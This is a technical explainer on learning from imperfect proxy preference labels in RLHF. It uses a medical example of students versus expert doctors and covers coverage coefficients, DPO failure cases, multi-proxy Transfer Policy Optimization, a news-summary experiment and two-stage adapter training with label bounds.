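An adapter that steep turns small errors in the proxy policy into large errors in the advice. Distinguishing a rate of 0.52 from one of 0.50 by nearly three standard errors takes about 10,000 proxy labels for each kind of patient. If the set of prompts is finite and the exact function exists, some $L$ always satisfies the inequality, so the practical question is how large $L$ is. This is a good reason to prefer the poster's version, which puts near-ties and exact ties on the same scale.

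### When the proxy is less decisive than the experts

The poster gives an example meant to satisfy all the conditions. Each input is five numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The true policy reduces them to a single number $u$, so $D = 1$, and turns $u$ into probabilities for three responses. The proxy policy divides the true log probabilities by $T = 5$, which is the change of scale described earlier.

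Suppose the true rewards of the three responses are $u$, 0 and $-u$, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. The true policy's probabilities are then proportional to $e^u$, 1 and $e^{-u}$, and the proxy policy's to $e^{u/5}$, 1 and $e^{-u/5}$. The true distribution at $u = 3$ is therefore the same as the proxy distribution at $u = 15$. If $u$ can take any value, the proxy policy can produce every distribution that the true policy produces, so image inclusion holds.

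With bounded rewards it fails. Suppose $u$ stays between −3 and 3. The table shows both policies at their most decisive.

| Policy at $u = 3$ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Proxy | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.163 |

The proxy policy never gives any response more than 54% probability, while the true policy gives up to 95%. The proxy policy can't produce any true distribution with $u$ above 0.6 or below −0.6. Changing the bound wouldn't help, because the proxy policy's widest reward gap is always a fifth of the true policy's.

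The theory requires bounded rewards. The region $V$ is bounded and $\phi$ is Lipschitz, so the distributions $\phi$ produces can't be arbitrarily far apart in the log distance. The preprint's bounds on the number of labels also assume a cap on the implied rewards. The example can't meet all the conditions under the log distance, because unbounded rewards break the condition on $\phi$ and bounded rewards break image inclusion. Measuring distance by differences in probability rather than log probability would avoid this conflict, but the preprint's label bounds use the log distance.

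The proxy can still be corrected exactly. Raising each proxy probability to the fifth power and rescaling recovers the true distribution, with an $L$ of at most 10. Image inclusion serves a narrower purpose, which is to let the developer keep the part of the proxy model that turns an encoding into responses and retrain only what comes before it. For that, it would be enough if $\phi$ could produce the experts' distributions from some encodings, even ones the proxy policy never uses. This is risky because the proxy labels contain no examples from those encodings, so the developer is relying on the model to extrapolate. A softmax extrapolates correctly to larger inputs here, but a flexible neural network might not.

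Zhu and colleagues call the conditions sufficient in their published abstract. The rescaled example shows that image inclusion isn't necessary, and the Lipschitz condition isn't either. Suppose the experienced doctor orders a test exactly when the students' probability of ordering one is above 30%. This rule jumps at 30%, so no $L$ works if the students' probabilities come arbitrarily close to 30% on both sides. But if the doctor is consistent, a developer who suspects a threshold can locate it to within about a thousandth of the range using ten well-chosen true labels.

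A correction that sees only the proxy policy's distribution can be exact only if prompts that are alike under the proxy preferences are also alike under the true preferences. A correction that also reads the prompt doesn't need this condition, but it needs more true labels.

### Test the groupings with real raters

Some evidence suggests that medical students don't group patients as experts do. Devantier, Minda and colleagues (2009), in *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task*, gave medical students, residents and endocrinologists ten sets of three hypothetical patients and asked which of two patients better matched the third. One resembled the third patient on the surface, for instance in age and gender, while the other shared a deeper feature, often how a doctor would have to manage the case. For example, a diabetic with severe arthritis and a blind diabetic look quite different,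 but both would struggle to inject their own insulin.

The students chose the deeper match significantly less often than the endocrinologists did ($p = 0.0006$), while the residents' choices did not differ detectably from the endocrinologists'. The study was small, with 15 students, 8 residents and 11 endocrinologists, and most invitees did not finish the task. It also measured which patients seemed more similar, which isn't quite the same as which ones should get identical advice. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that basic training is enough for raters to share experts' level sets. If a developer can choose between many labels from students and somewhat fewer from residents, the residents' labels may be the better choice.

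The same pattern appears in other fields. Devantier and colleagues describe a study in which Chi and colleagues asked physics undergraduates and PhD students to sort 24 problems into groups. The undergraduates sorted them by surface features, such as the physical set-up, while the PhD students sorted them by the principle needed to solve them. *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* cites similar results for chemistry and biology.

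Experts also group things differently for different purposes. In another study that Devantier and colleagues discuss, taxonomists sorted trees largely by evolutionary relationship, while landscape architects and maintenance workers sorted them by use, into groups such as weed trees and ornamental flowering trees. A developer should therefore ask experts whether two prompts call for the same response. Asking only whether the prompts are similar might produce groupings unrelated to the model's task.

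To test this directly, the developer can list pairs of prompts for which the proxy policy has nearly identical distributions, leave out mere paraphrases, and show experts the same two responses under each prompt. Suppose the experts would choose one of the responses 90% of the time under the first prompt. If they would choose it 10% of the time under the second, two labels, one per prompt, will differ 82% of the time. If they would choose it 90% of the time under the second as well, the labels will differ 18% of the time. A few repeat labels are usually enough to tell these cases apart. If 60 randomly chosen pairs contain no real conflict, the developer can be 95% confident that the conflict rate among such pairs is below about 5%.

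The log distance takes the largest difference over all responses, including absurd ones that no user will ever see, so it makes more sense to compute it over a list of plausible responses. The same pairs also give a rough estimate of $L$, as the ratio of the true distance to the proxy distance. Sampling error makes this ratio very large when the proxy distance is close to zero, so the estimate should come from pairs whose proxy distance is clearly larger than the sampling error.

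Random pairs can miss rare but serious confusions, so a developer may want to search for those deliberately. Vision researchers can do this with model metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce the same activations in a network layer as some natural input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used them in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the team tested more than a dozen image-recognition architectures and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 kinds of object. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Adversarial training of the networks helped most but did not close the gap between the networks and people.

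For text, a developer could have a model rewrite each prompt to change one important fact, such as when the headache comes on, and keep the rewrites that barely change the proxy policy's distribution. Experts would then judge whether the change should have mattered. A search like this finds the worst confusions but gives little evidence of how common they are. Metamers are also very unnatural inputs, so the results for images don't show that a network confuses ordinary cases.

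As another check, the developer can fit two models on the sample with both kinds of label. One predicts the true labels from the proxy reward gap alone, and the other also uses features of the prompt. If the second predicts held-out true labels better, the reward gap is missing something that matters to the experts. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because with few true labels the larger model may have failed to learn how the prompt features matter.

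Image inclusion is easier to check, at least roughly. In the rescaled example, the true raters choose the best response over the middle one up to 95% of the time, while the proxy raters do so at most 65% of the time. A developer who sees a difference like this across all prompts should try rescaling before concluding that the proxy raters lack some kind of judgement.

$D$ is easier to estimate when questions have a fixed set of answers, such as a list of treatments. The developer records the proxy policy's log probability for every treatment on every prompt and counts how many principal components account for nearly all of the variation. This count tends to overestimate $D$, because a curved surface can extend in more directions than it has dimensions.

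### What an AI judge's activations keep

For an AI judge, a case is a prompt with two responses, and the verdict sorts all cases into just two groups. An adapter that receives only the verdict can learn just two numbers: how often the experts prefer the first response when the judge picks it, and how often they prefer it when the judge picks the second. The judge's stated probability contains more information than the verdict. Its full activations contain at least as much as the probability, because the judge computes both the probability and the verdict from them. Cases with the same verdict can have very different activations.

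The extra information is useful only if it tracks the true labels, and Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes suggest that some of it does. They distinguish between claiming that a probe can predict the human label from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge uses the probe's information to reach its verdict. They have evidence for only the first two claims. In 41 judges, copying in activations from another run could flip the verdict starting a little over halfway through the network, well before the layer where the verdict becomes readable. A developer who only wants better labels doesn't need the third claim.

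The probes need human labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction in the activations that represents length, the judges' length bias disappeared but their agreement with humans did not improve. Removing a bias evidently isn't enough to restore the distinction it had hidden. With 256 human labels, a probe with only 41 parameters averaged 68.2% accuracy across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The judges' own verdicts averaged 56.8%, averaging over both answer orders gave 60.0%, and a prompt telling the judges to ignore length and position gave 61.7%.

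Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained small models on the corrected labels. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked 46.3% of held-out pairs correctly when trained on one judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels, and 82.5% with human labels. The probe's labels closed most of the gap to human labels, but the test had only 80 pairs, and on this benchmark the trained model may have learned little more than a preference for short answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels improved the trained models by only about 1.6 points on average.

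The probes made no difference on two sets of Indian-language tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. They also failed when the researchers moved them from one benchmark to another without new human labels, so a developer can't fit a probe on public data and expect it to find what the experts care about. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest first checking how well length alone predicts the true labels. In their eight benchmarks, probing was clearly worthwhile when a classifier using only length was right at least 75% of the time.

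## Check that the data contain the responses the true raters would choose

Raters can only compare the responses they see. If every pair in a dataset compares painkillers with rest, an experienced doctor who would prefer a blood test can't say so, and correcting the labels won't reveal that preference. So before correcting the labels, a developer should check that the responses the true raters would choose appear in the data often enough to learn from.

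### Support and coverage

A policy's support for a given prompt is the set of responses it gives non-zero probability. Unlike image inclusion, support doesn't depend on how probable those responses are.

Language models have full support almost automatically, because their final layer, a softmax, gives every token a positive probability. But the data can still lack some responses, because many sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens and some datasets use a fixed list of answers. If a response that the true policy would produce can never occur in the data, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

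But full support promises very little. A response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ is in the support and will never turn up in a dataset. The practical question is coverage, or how often the needed responses appear. For a target policy $\pi$ and a data-collecting policy $\mu$, the coverage coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Cov}^{\pi \mid \mu} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

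It equals 1 when the two policies are the same and is larger otherwise. Suppose the true policy prescribes painkillers to 10% of patients with a morning headache and orders a blood test for 90%, while the data-collecting policy recommends painkillers 99.9% of the time and the test 0.1%. The coefficient is

$$0.1 \times \frac{0.1}{0.999} + 0.9 \times \frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 810$$

Nearly all of this comes from the blood test. If the data came from the true policy instead, they would cover the other policy with a coefficient of only about 10.

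Dividing the number of responses by the coefficient gives an effective sample size, which is roughly how many responses drawn directly from the target policy would be as informative as the reweighted data. Here, 10,000 responses are about as informative as 12 from the target policy. If the developer draws both responses in each pair from the policy that generated the data, only about one pair in 500 compares the test with painkillers, and there is a 14% chance that 1,000 pairs include no such comparison.

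The coefficient is an average over prompts, so it can hide a serious gap on a small share of them. If it is 810 for 1% of prompts and 1 for all the others, the average is about 9. Checking each important topic separately is safer.

### How coverage limits what labels can teach

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on learning from a fixed dataset in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preferences.) Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) restate it with the coverage coefficient in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's value, meaning its average true reward minus the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

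$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\, e^{2R}\; \mathrm{Cov}^{\pi \mid \mu}\, \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every candidate policy $\pi$ at once. Here $n$ is the number of true comparisons, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that the true raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the optimal policy is among the candidates.

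Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and so does keeping the error the same when the coefficient doubles. The second increase is partly due to the method. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a bound for another method in which the error grows only with the square root of the coefficient, so doubling the coefficient only doubles the comparisons needed. The headache data would then need 810 times as many comparisons as data with perfect coverage, instead of about 656,000 times as many. The constants in both bounds are too large for a developer to work out how many comparisons to buy, but the bounds are useful for comparing one dataset with another.

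Better algorithms can speed up learning. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee in which halving the error takes only about twice as many labels. The guarantee still depends on coverage, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this dependence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any method restricted to pairs from a fixed policy, there are cases in which the expected KL divergence between the true policy and the learned one eventually falls no faster than coverage divided by $n$.

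The first bound holds for every candidate policy, so the developer can expect a result nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well. If many responses in the data recommend painkillers or rest but hardly any recommend blood tests, the model can still learn when to recommend rest. This only works if the training method guards against overrating responses that are rare in the data, and DPO doesn't. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail unless the data cover every policy it might produce.

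Liu, Lu and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses, so it is lowest when the second has probability zero. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split between the first response and the third. A policy that gives half of it to the third, the worst response, therefore fits the data perfectly.

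The KL penalty may not prevent this, because the KL divergence can stay small even when the probability of one response rises enormously. Suppose training raises a response's probability from $10^{-20}$ to 1%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.4, but the reference policy's coverage coefficient for the new policy is about $10^{16}$. The developer would be relying on a reward estimate for a response the raters almost certainly never saw.

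Liu, Lu and colleagues' regularized preference optimization (RPO) adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for imitating responses the data cover well, such as the preferred ones. In the example above, RPO puts all the probability on the first response. However, Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that RPO's guarantee can fail unless the set of candidate policies is convex, which isn't true of language models. Their method replaces the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the DPO score with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. With $R/\beta = 10$, the KL penalty lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, while the new penalty limits the increase to roughly elevenfold, up to a constant.

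Which responses the raters compare also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, so coverage is excellent. But the model has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can only make A more likely by making B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ to match them. With $\beta = 1$, A ends up with a probability of about 67% and B, the best response, with 9%. The average true reward falls from 1.00 to 0.85, even with unlimited error-free data. Real models are far more flexible, but it is still worth counting how often the best responses are compared with their close competitors.

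### Estimate coverage and improve it

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. For long responses, the exact figure would also be misleading, because two letters recommending the same blood test in different words count as different responses, and each may be extremely improbable. Kim and colleagues instead measure coverage by features of the responses, which can give a coefficient much smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities.

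A developer can do something similar by sorting responses into kinds, such as "orders a test" and "prescribes painkillers". For a random sample of prompts, the true raters write or describe the response they would choose. The developer then counts how often the data-collecting policy produces each kind of response to similar prompts. If the true raters want a blood test 90% of the time and none of 1,000 sampled responses orders one, the policy probably orders one less than 0.3% of the time. The coefficient is then at least 270, and the sample sets no upper limit on it.

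Adding expert responses is a very effective remedy. If a tenth of the responses came from the true policy and the rest from the original one, the blood test would make up about 9% of the data instead of 0.1%, and the coefficient would fall from 810 to about 9. In general, if a share $s$ of the data comes from the true policy, the coefficient can't exceed $1/s$, whatever the rest contains. Proxy raters can label the new responses too, but those labels will also need correcting.

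Rewriting the prompts may take fewer resources, and better prompts can raise the share of good responses before anyone labels them. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) explains that when few of the chosen responses are good, DPO gets little direct signal to make good responses more likely.

The developer can also use best-of-$N$ sampling, which means generating $N$ responses to each prompt and keeping the ones that a proxy reward model ranks highest. Coverage limits this method too. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that its shortfall depends on how often the target policy produces responses that are at least $N$ times as probable under that policy as under the model generating the samples. In the headache example, the blood test is 900 times as probable under the true policy as under the generating model. A batch of 32 samples would include it only about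 3% of the time, and no reward model could select it from the other batches.

### When a better policy gives better coverage

Another option is to collect responses from a policy that is already closer to the true one. A proxy policy might serve, but a developer rarely knows the coverage coefficient of each candidate. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that, under the KL penalty, a candidate's value is enough to bound it. If $\pi^\dagger$ is the true policy, then

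$$\mathrm{Cov}^{\pi^\dagger \mid \pi} \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(z) = \frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\log z}$$

The bound applies to any policy that changes the reference probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$ in either direction. Policies that are optimal for rewards between 0 and $R$ always meet this condition.

Huang, Li and colleagues derive the result from known inequalities between divergences, but there is also a direct argument. The shortfall in value, $J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi)$, equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\dagger)$, by the same algebra that gave the optimal policy for DPO. Let $u = \pi^\dagger(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$. Its average over responses from $\pi$ is 1, so

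$$\mathrm{Cov}^{\pi^\dagger \mid \pi} - 1 = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(u-1)^2\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\dagger) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u - 1 - \log u\big]$$

For each response, the first quantity in brackets is $\kappa(u)$ times the second. Since $\kappa$ increases with $u$, and $u$ is at most $e^{2R/\beta}$, replacing $\kappa(u)$ with $\kappa(e^{2R/\beta})$ gives the bound.

This fails without the penalty ($\beta = 0$). Suppose there are two treatments with rewards of $R$ and $R - 2\varepsilon$. The optimal policy always chooses the first. A policy that always chooses the second loses only $2\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small, but it never produces the optimal treatment, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. The penalty rules out such a policy by keeping the candidates' probabilities within a fixed factor of the reference policy's. The guarantee doesn't apply to a model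 that training has pushed outside that range, even if $\beta$ is positive.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on $R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 9.3, so a shortfall of 0.1 guarantees a coefficient of at most 1.93. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 485 million, and the same shortfall guarantees only the trivial limit of $e^{20}$, which follows from the cap on $u$ alone. To guarantee a coefficient of at most 2, the shortfall would have to be about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. When the penalty is weak, the result only gives reason to hope that good policies make good data collectors.

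Actual coverage can be much better than the bound. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where the proxy raters swapped the top two, the bound is about 25 with $R = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, but the proxy policy's actual coefficient is 2.0. The reference policy has a lower coefficient, 1.5, and a smaller shortfall, 0.31 compared with 0.42. The proxy policy earns more reward on average, but its penalty for leaving the reference policy is larger than the gain. A developer who compares candidates by reward alone could therefore pick the worse source of data.

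### Choosing among several proxy rewards

Huang, Li and colleagues use this result in Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), an algorithm for a developer who has several proxy reward models and doesn't know which is best. TPO uses these models only to decide which responses to show the true raters, who supply every label. A bad proxy can therefore waste labels on unhelpful responses, but it can't put wrong preferences into the data.

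In a fixed share $\alpha$ of its rounds, TPO runs an ordinary learning algorithm that collects its own data. In each remaining round, it chooses either the optimal policy for one of the proxy rewards or a policy it trains with RPO on all the true labels so far. It then draws one response from the chosen policy and one from the reference policy, and collects a true label for the pair.

To score proxy policy $w$, TPO fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the true labels and computes

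$$\hat V_w = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N_w}}$$

where $N_w$ is the number of labels collected with that policy and $b$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus makes TPO try policies it knows little about, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. For its own policy, TPO uses a cautious lower estimate. It picks the candidate with the highest score, so it stops relying on the proxies once even the cautious estimate of its own policy beats the generous estimates of theirs. This happens eventually because its own policy keeps improving, while each imperfect proxy policy has a fixed shortfall.

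The theory measures regret, the total value lost over all rounds compared with using the true policy. If there are $W$ proxies and the best falls short by $\Delta$, they provide most of their benefit during roughly the first $W^2/\Delta^2$ rounds. For four proxies and a shortfall of 0.1, that is about 1,600 labels, ignoring constants that may be large. After that, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the set of policies is. If every proxy is poor, the rounds spent on transfer lose at most about $1/\alpha$ times as much as ordinary learning would, which limits negative transfer. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the regret of a simpler method that follows its current best estimate never exceeds a fixed constant. Proxies may therefore matter mainly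 when true labels are scarce.

TPO's value estimates require too much computation for large models, so the practical version uses win rates. It counts how often each proxy's responses beat those of the model being trained and favours the proxy with the highest rate, again adding a bonus for uncertainty. If no proxy does well enough, the model learns from its own responses.

The theory behind this version is weaker. If a policy $\pi$ beats the true policy with probability $P$, its coverage coefficient must satisfy

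$$\mathrm{Cov}^{\pi^\dagger \mid \pi} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\gamma + 2P)\,\log\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}}}$$

for any $\gamma > 0$. A very low win rate is thus a sign of poor coverage, but a high one doesn't prove that coverage is good. Even a win rate of 1% only shows that the coefficient is at least about 2.7, and a rate of 25% or more shows nothing. A policy can also win often by moving a long way from the reference policy, which may hurt its coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice and favour such policies anyway, because they are likely to cover high-reward responses.

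### A test on news summaries

Huang, Li and colleagues tested the practical version on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, and used a reward model built on Llama 3 8B in place of human raters. The four proxies were ROUGE-Lsum and BERTScore, which are automatic scores of similarity to the human-written summary, and the log probabilities that two larger models, T5-base and T5-large, assigned to each summary.

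Training ran for three iterations of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote 36 summaries. The chosen proxy picked the best four of the first 32, and the last four were kept without filtering. The simulated rater scored all eight, and the highest and lowest formed a preference pair. The proxy won if the top summary was one of its four. To discourage weak proxies, the researchers set the win rate of the model's own responses at 55% instead of 50%.

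Training on the model's own summaries, chosen by a proxy, worked better than training on summaries written by T5-base or T5-large. Huang, Li and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too unlikely to produce the larger models' summaries itself. This is a reason for developers not to fill a dataset with another model's outputs just because they are better.

The table shows how often TPO's final model beat three alternatives under each of three training methods. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss, and XPO adds a term that encourages exploration. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over three runs.

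| Training method | Against no proxies | Against ROUGE-Lsum only | Against T5-large only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.0% ± 1.2 | 53.3% ± 1.5 | 50.6% ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 55.3% ± 1.1 | 51.8% ± 0.5 | 50.3% ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 53.8% ± 2.9 | 49.2% ± 1.1 |

The gains over training without proxies are small. T5-large was the best proxy, and using it alone did about as well as TPO, so TPO's main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which proxy to trust. As the model improved, the proxies' win rates fell, and by the third iteration TPO had largely gone back to using the model's own responses.

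The experiment compared models trained on the same number of prompts, so it doesn't show how many true labels the proxies would save. A reward model can easily score eight summaries per prompt, but that would be a lot of work for a doctor. The simulated rater also never contradicted itself. Noise from real raters would make it harder to tell a good proxy from a mediocre one, particularly when their win rates differ by only a few points.

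## Train on the proxy labels first, then fit a small adapter on the true ones

Once the data contain the right responses, a developer can train most of the model on the proxy labels and use the true labels only to train a small part that corrects the rest. Zhu and colleagues give a theory of when this split is possible and what the small part looks like.

### The shared parts and the adapter

Under the conditions on level sets, image inclusion, dimension and smoothness, Zhu and colleagues prove that the two policies can be written as

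$$\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x) = \phi\big(\Theta\,\tau(x)\big), \qquad \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x) = \phi\big(\Theta\, a(\tau(x))\big)$$

The encoder $\tau$ turns a prompt into $D+1$ non-negative weights that sum to one. The matrix $\Theta$ turns the weights into a point in the $D$-dimensional region $V$, and the decoder $\phi$ turns the point into a distribution over responses. The true policy uses the same three parts and differs only in the adapter $a$, a Lipschitz function that replaces one set of weights with another.

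Take $D = 1$ and two possible treatments, a blood test and painkillers. Let $V$ be the range of probabilities of a blood test from 10% to 90%. A single weight $t$ between 0 and 1 then gives a patient's position in that range, since the other weight is $1-t$.

| Kind of patient | Students order a test | Doctor orders a test | Adapter's input $t$ | Adapter's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning headache | 10% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
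| Fever | 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Back pain | 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

The students are wrong about every kind of patient, but a curve through three points corrects them.

The proof uses the fact that the region $V$ has $D+1$ corners and any point in it is a weighted average of them. For each prompt $x$, we apply the inverse of the decoder to the proxy distribution to get a point in $V$. We call that point's corner weights $\tau(x)$ and make the corners the columns of $\Theta$, which gives the first formula.

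If prompts with the same proxy distribution also share a true distribution, some function $F$ converts the proxy policy into the true one. Image inclusion ensures that the decoder can produce everything $F$ outputs, so $\phi^{-1} \circ F \circ \phi$ is a well-defined map from $V$ to itself. This map is Lipschitz because $\phi$, $F$ and $\phi^{-1}$ all are.

The last step of the proof expresses this movement in terms of the corner weights. If the corners don't all lie in a flat slice of the space, each point has exactly one set of weights, so the conversion is immediate. Otherwise, several sets of weights give the same point, and the proof uses the centre of those sets.

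An adapter exists for any suitable encoder, matrix and decoder that together reproduce the proxy policy. So it doesn't matter that many combinations fit the proxy labels equally well, as long as the decoder is invertible and smooth in both directions.

### The two training stages

The theorem suggests the following procedure, where $s_\pi$ is the DPO score defined earlier.

1. Choose $D$ and build a model of the form $\tilde\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) = \phi_\theta(\Theta\,\tau_\theta(x))$.
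2. Train all three parts on the $\tilde n$ proxy pairs by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} \log \sigma\big(s_{\tilde\pi_\theta}(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_{w,i}) - s_{\tilde\pi_\theta}(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_{l,i})\big)$$

3. Freeze the encoder, the matrix and the decoder, and insert an adapter between the encoder and the matrix. Call the resulting policy $\pi_a$.
4. Train only the adapter, on the $n$ true pairs, by minimising

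$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(s_{\pi_a}(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_{\pi_a}(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

In the preprint's formula for the second loss, the adapter appears where $\pi_a$ should be. This looks like a slip, because the adapter outputs weights and the loss is computed from response probabilities.

Both losses must use the original reference policy. It's easy to get this wrong, since a common way to fine-tune in stages is to take the latest checkpoint as the new reference. If the proxy policy becomes the reference in the second stage, the optimal policy is proportional to

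$$\tilde\pi\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(\tilde r + r)/\beta}$$

so the model learns the sum of the two rewards. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The sums are 3, 3 and 0, and A and B end up tied at 49% each, however many true labels the developer buys.

$D$ must be large enough for the model to reproduce the proxy policy, but a larger $D$ means the adapter needs more true labels. Proxy labels are cheap, so a developer can raise $D$ until the loss on held-out proxy pairs stops falling.

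The bottleneck is harder to arrange. In the theorem, the decoder receives only the $D$ numbers that describe its point in $V$. In an ordinary language model, the later layers can read from every prompt token while the model generates its response, so information about the prompt can bypass an adapter in the middle. Such an adapter may still work well, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What the label bounds can tell a developer

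Zhu and colleagues give two bounds on the number of true labels. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest acceptable difference, for any candidate policy, between its average loss on the training labels and its expected loss on new ones. For comparison, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. With the shared parts known, the number of labels is of order

$$\frac{D}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{96\,L_\phi \|\Theta\|\, L_a \sqrt{D}}{\epsilon}\right)^{D} \log\frac{96\,L_\phi\|\Theta\|\sqrt{D}}{\epsilon}$$

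where $L_\phi$ and $L_a$ are the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the adapter, and $\|\Theta\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Without proxy labels, it is of order

$$\frac{D'}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{48\,L_\phi \|\Theta\|\, L_a E \sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon}\right)^{D'} \log\frac{48\,L_\phi\|\Theta\|\,L_a E\sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon}$$

Here $D'$ is the dimension of a general-purpose embedding of the prompts, and $E$ depends on the size of the embedding space. Both formulas omit a factor for the cap on rewards and a small term for the confidence level.

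The exponent $D$ comes from a counting argument. A Lipschitz adapter can't change much over a short distance, so its values on a fine grid determine it almost completely. With all constants equal to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bracket in the first formula allows for 960 grid points when $D = 1$ and about 1.8 million when $D = 2$. There must be enough labels to rule out wrong values at every grid point.

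| Dimension | Labels to fit an adapter ($D$) | Labels to learn from scratch ($D'$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 2.7 billion | 600 million |
| 3 | 10 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

When the dimensions are equal and $E = 1$, the adapter has the larger bound, so its advantage comes entirely from $D$ being smaller than $D'$. With a 768-dimensional prompt embedding, the second formula gives more than $10^{3000}$ labels, and almost any adapter would seem to need few labels by comparison.

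These bounds show how quickly the need for true labels can grow with each extra dimension that a flexible adapter has to handle, but a developer can't use them to decide how many labels to collect. The formula gives 660,000 because it allows the adapter to be any smooth curve. If the developer knows that the proxy differs from the true raters only by a change of scale, the adapter has one parameter, and in the earlier example 400 true labels estimated it to within about 8%.

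### Does the theory prove an improvement?

Zhu and colleagues write both bounds with the symbol $\Omega$, which usually marks a lower bound, but the proofs show only that this many labels are enough. A smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that the other needs more labels. It is still believable that the other does need more, because learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function takes exponentially more data as the number of inputs grows, at least in the worst case.

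The comparison is also unfair because the bound for learning from scratch allows the true policy to be any smooth function of the prompt embedding, while the theorem's conditions imply that the policy depends on only $D$ numbers. A developer without proxy labels could start from a pretrained model that already represents those numbers and might need few true labels.

The first bound also assumes that training on the proxy labels recovers the encoder, matrix and decoder exactly. With finite data there will be errors, and a steep adapter magnifies them. The adapter has to be steep when, for example, the students barely distinguish two kinds of headache.

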